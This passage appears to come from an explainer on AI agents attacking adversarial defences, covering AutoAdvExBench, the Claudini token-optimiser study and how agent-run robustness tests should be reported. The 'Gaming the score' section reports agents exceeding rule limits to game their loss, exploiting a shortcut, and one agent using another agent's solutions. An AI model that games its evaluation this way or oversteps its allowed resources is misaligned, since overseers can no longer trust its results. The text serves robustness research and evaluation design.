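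An earlier attempt at automation, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), split known attacks into a collection of reusable parts and used a program to search for the combination that worked best against a given defence. The program matched or improved on some hand-built attacks, including some whose techniques were not in its collection. But the collection was incomplete, and according to the paper, experts would still have to design new types of attack. An agent can write whatever code it needs to attack a defence, so it does not depend on a fixed collection.

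### AutoAdvExBench

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents attack defences for image classifiers. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this paper and the 2020 study. For each defence, the agent can receive the paper that describes it, the source code, a working program that runs the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of all 1,000 images within the budget, which is 8 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for MNIST. It may use any method, with no limit on time, computing power or failed attempts.

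Anyone can score an attack without a judge by running the defended model on the altered images and counting the right answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the remaining accuracy of every defence in sorted order. When they need a single number, they count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on clean images, for example from 90% to below 45%. That defence would count as broken at 40%, even if a better attack would reduce its accuracy to zero. Even a perfect attacker might not break every defence by this measure, because some are partly robust. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has about 87% accuracy on clean images and 44% under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly avoid counting as broken.

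The benchmark has 75 defences in two groups. For the first, the team searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that covered varied defences and had public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked documentation. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 defences come from a Google self-study course, which contains published defences rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. Many tests of AI hacking use similar exercises, so comparing the two groups shows how well results on exercises carry over to real code.

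| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures for Opus 4 and the ensemble come from the version that Carlini and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in July 2025. Opus 4 did only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many of the research defences, so someone who tested both models only on the exercises would have missed most of the improvement.

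### Why research code was harder

General-purpose coding agents did not break any of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through four steps. The numbers show how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each step:

1. Write a program that takes an image and returns the defended model's scores (31 defences).
2. Make the program differentiable, so that the agent can compute gradients (22).
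3. Run the one-step fast gradient sign attack, to check that the gradients point in a useful direction (13).
4. Extend this to PGD, with many steps (11).

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. Many defences process the image with complicated Python code, which the agent could not convert into the required form. For some randomised defences, it wrote a correct program but did not recognise it as correct, because the outputs did not match exactly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 11 out of 35, or 31%.

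The failures at later steps had more to do with the attacks themselves. In one case the agent put the whole non-differentiable part of a defence inside a block and invented a gradient for it that just returned the sum of the image's pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that led PGD in the wrong direction, the agent never found the right fix. Such fixes are much of what distinguishes an adaptive attack from a standard one, so in early 2025 the harder part of the work still needed a person.

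### Newer models

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The latest model in the benchmark's public run logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models.

Results from ordinary computer security suggest that those models would do much better. In *ExploitGym* (2026), agents had to turn flaws in real software into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 120 times. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had not planted a way in, so the task was less like an exercise than many earlier tests. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its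 Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

Breaking into networks is a different skill from making adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that the internet probably has thousands of tutorials on common software exploits, so models may be better at those. But many of the models' failures in 2025 were ordinary programming problems, which newer models should handle better.

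A new test would also need new defences. Other researchers have published attacks on some of the 51 current defences, and a model may have seen those attacks in training. This hardly mattered in 2025, because the agents did little better even when given the attack paper. A stronger agent could follow the paper, so a high score on the old defences would be weaker evidence that it can attack a new one.

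### Claudini

*Claudini* (2026) gave newer models a narrower task. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, did not write jailbreaks or other attack text. It wrote optimisers, programs that search for a short string of tokens that makes a language model produce a chosen output. The agent repeated four steps:

1. Read the code and results of the methods tried so far.
2. Propose a new method and write a program for it.
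3. Run the program on a set of training targets with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Study the results and start again, with the new method added to the collection.

In the main experiment, each target was a string of ten random tokens, and the optimiser could choose 15 tokens of input. Because the targets were random, a method could not do well by exploiting the meaning of the text. The score was the loss, which falls as the model gives the target a higher probability. A target token has a loss of 0.12 if the model gives it a probability of 89%, and 2.12 if the probability is 12%.

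The researchers limited every method to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack, so that none could win by running for longer. That is roughly enough to run a model with 7 billion parameters forwards and backwards 100,000 times on such short texts. They then tested the finished methods on targets the agent had never seen and on two models not used in the search.

They compared the results with 33 earlier methods. To make the comparison fairer, they used Optuna, a program that tunes settings automatically, to try 100 combinations for each of the 25 best methods. The agent overtook the best tuned method on its sixth attempt and eventually reached about a tenth of that method's loss on the training targets. The table shows the loss on held-out targets. Each figure is for the best method of its kind on that model, so the figures in a column can come from different methods.

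| Model attacked | Earlier methods | Earlier methods, tuned | Agent's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in the search) | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B (not used in the search) | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Lowest average for a single method | 3.23 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The agent's methods were clearly the best on average, but earlier methods did better on two of the five models. One of these was Llama-2-7B, even though the agent ran 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. An evaluator should therefore add an agent's attacks to the existing ones and take the best result for each input.

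The comparison may also favour the agent. Optuna tuned the earlier methods only on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the agent worked on three models. The researchers also removed jailbreak-specific parts from some earlier methods, and they caution that a method with a poor score here is not necessarily weak.

The gains carried over to models that developers had designed or trained to resist attacks. How large the gains look depends on how much effort went into the older methods. A blog post about the first version of the study, *AI Agent Research*, reports success rates against one defended model of 56% for the best earlier method and 100% for the agent's. In the current version, the agent's best method still scores 100%, but the best earlier method scores 82% after tuning.

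### How much the agent relied on earlier work

Both agents did far worse without a library of earlier methods. Opus 4.6 reached a training loss of 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods and their results, but only 2.12 when it started with just one. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03 respectively. Both could use the internet. Opus found another published method there, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the one it had.

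Even with the library, most of the progress came from combining existing methods and tuning them. Few ideas were new, and most of those were ways to get the search moving again when it got stuck. *Claudini* suggests the setup may be the reason, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher can try smaller steps.

The thirteen attacks of 2020 also used only known techniques, so relying on known methods is a smaller weakness than it may seem. The hard part then was finding what was obstructing the attack and choosing a suitable loss. In the *Claudini* experiments the researchers had already chosen the loss, and the agent only improved the search. The agents in AutoAdvExBench had to do all of these steps themselves.

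The 2020 claim therefore no longer holds for designing the search. Agents have also carried out complete attacks on some published defences, but in the 2025 results they failed on most research code.

### Gaming the score

In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began to game the test. It used longer strings than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and began each search from the best string found in the previous one, which got around the limit on computation. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on held-out targets.

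Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that testing on held-out targets did not expose. The input was longer than the target, so the agent could start the search with the target in the input. This works for any target, so the shortcut's loss on held-out targets was only 0.04, compared with 0.26 for Opus 4.6's best method. But it did worse than the tuned earlier methods against a defended model. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

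In another run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude agent working on the same processors and tried to build on Claude's solutions. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point. An evaluator who wants independent results has to keep the agents apart, and someone has to read the winning program as well as check its score.

### An automated attack as the minimum standard

*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should withstand this kind of search before anyone accepts claims about its robustness. A search in which the agent finds nothing is harder to interpret than a successful attack, which disproves the claim.

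Low cost is a strong argument for the proposal. In AutoAdvExBench, attacking a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At the higher price, attacking all 75 defences would cost about $280. Researchers have re-examined few defences by hand, but at these prices conferences could have an agent attack every defence submitted to them. A search like *Claudini*'s needs more computing power because the agent runs many complete attacks.

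Unlike the inventors of a defence, an agent also has no stake in it. But if the inventors run the agent, they choose the model, write the instructions and decide when to stop. The choice of model made a large difference in *Claudini*. On the same task, the best held-out loss was 0.24 with Kimi K2.6 and 3.64 with GLM-5.1, worse than the 2.45 of the best tuned earlier method. Inventors who used GLM-5.1 could truthfully report that their defence had withstood an agent's search, although a stronger attack already existed. It would be better for someone else to run the agent, or for the field to agree on a setup.

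A failed attack by a weak agent is poor evidence that a defence is robust. Suppose 90 of 100 new defences have a serious weakness, and an agent finds it in 37% of those cases. The agent breaks 33 defences and leaves 67 unbroken, of which 57 are weak. If the agent found 90% of the weaknesses, 19 defences would remain unbroken, and nine of them, almost half, would be weak.

Agent runs are also hard to repeat. In one *Claudini* experiment, two independent runs produced very different optimisers, which succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 test cases, a difference of only two cases. Two runs are too few to show how much the results usually vary. If the company that provides the model changes or withdraws it, nobody can repeat the run. Publishing the programs the agent wrote, as the *Claudini* researchers did, lets others run them without the agent.

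### Scores that age

The true robust accuracy of an unchanged defence stays the same, but its lowest measured accuracy can fall as attackers improve. An AutoAttack score from 2020 is still repeatable because the attacks are fixed, but withstanding "the best available agent" becomes weaker evidence of robustness with each new model. AISI's hardest network would still look secure if the institute had stopped testing after GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through it, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

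Results can differ between versions of the same model. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, another of the institute's simulated networks. AISI reported that a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Results also depend on the amount of computation. AISI had given the early version 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving when it reached that limit.

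An adversarial example keeps working for as long as the defence stays the same, so successful attacks do not become outdated in this way. A public leaderboard could therefore store every successful attack program and run them all against each new defence. For each defence that is still unbroken, the leaderboard should list the date of the last attempt and the agent that made it.

### What a report should state

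A report on an attack by an agent needs more detail than the name of the model. The entries in this table are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | Robust accuracy is at most 41% with a budget of 8 |
| Agent | Model name and exact version, with its instructions and tools |
| Date | 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Computation | Five separate runs of 100 million tokens; 10¹⁷ operations per attack; accuracy was still falling at the end |
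| Access | Source code, parameters and 40 earlier attacks; no internet |
| Human help | One correction, after the agent exceeded the budget |
| Known cases | The same setup broke 22 of 24 defences known to be weak |

The last entry helps readers judge a failed attack. The known cases should include messy research code as well as exercises, and preferably defences whose weaknesses became public after the agent's language model finished training. The evaluator should also run the agent's attack on the undefended model and, where it applies, use the binarization test, which plants an adversarial example for the attack to find.

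A separate program, which the agent cannot change, should check that every altered image is within the budget and that the original defence misclassifies it. The evaluator should hold back some images until the agent has finished, and compare the agent's attack with a standard attack suite image by image.

The report should also record how far the agent got. For 20 of the 51 research defences in AutoAdvExBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never produced a working version of the model to attack. High accuracy in those cases reflects a programming failure, so the report should list those defences as untested.
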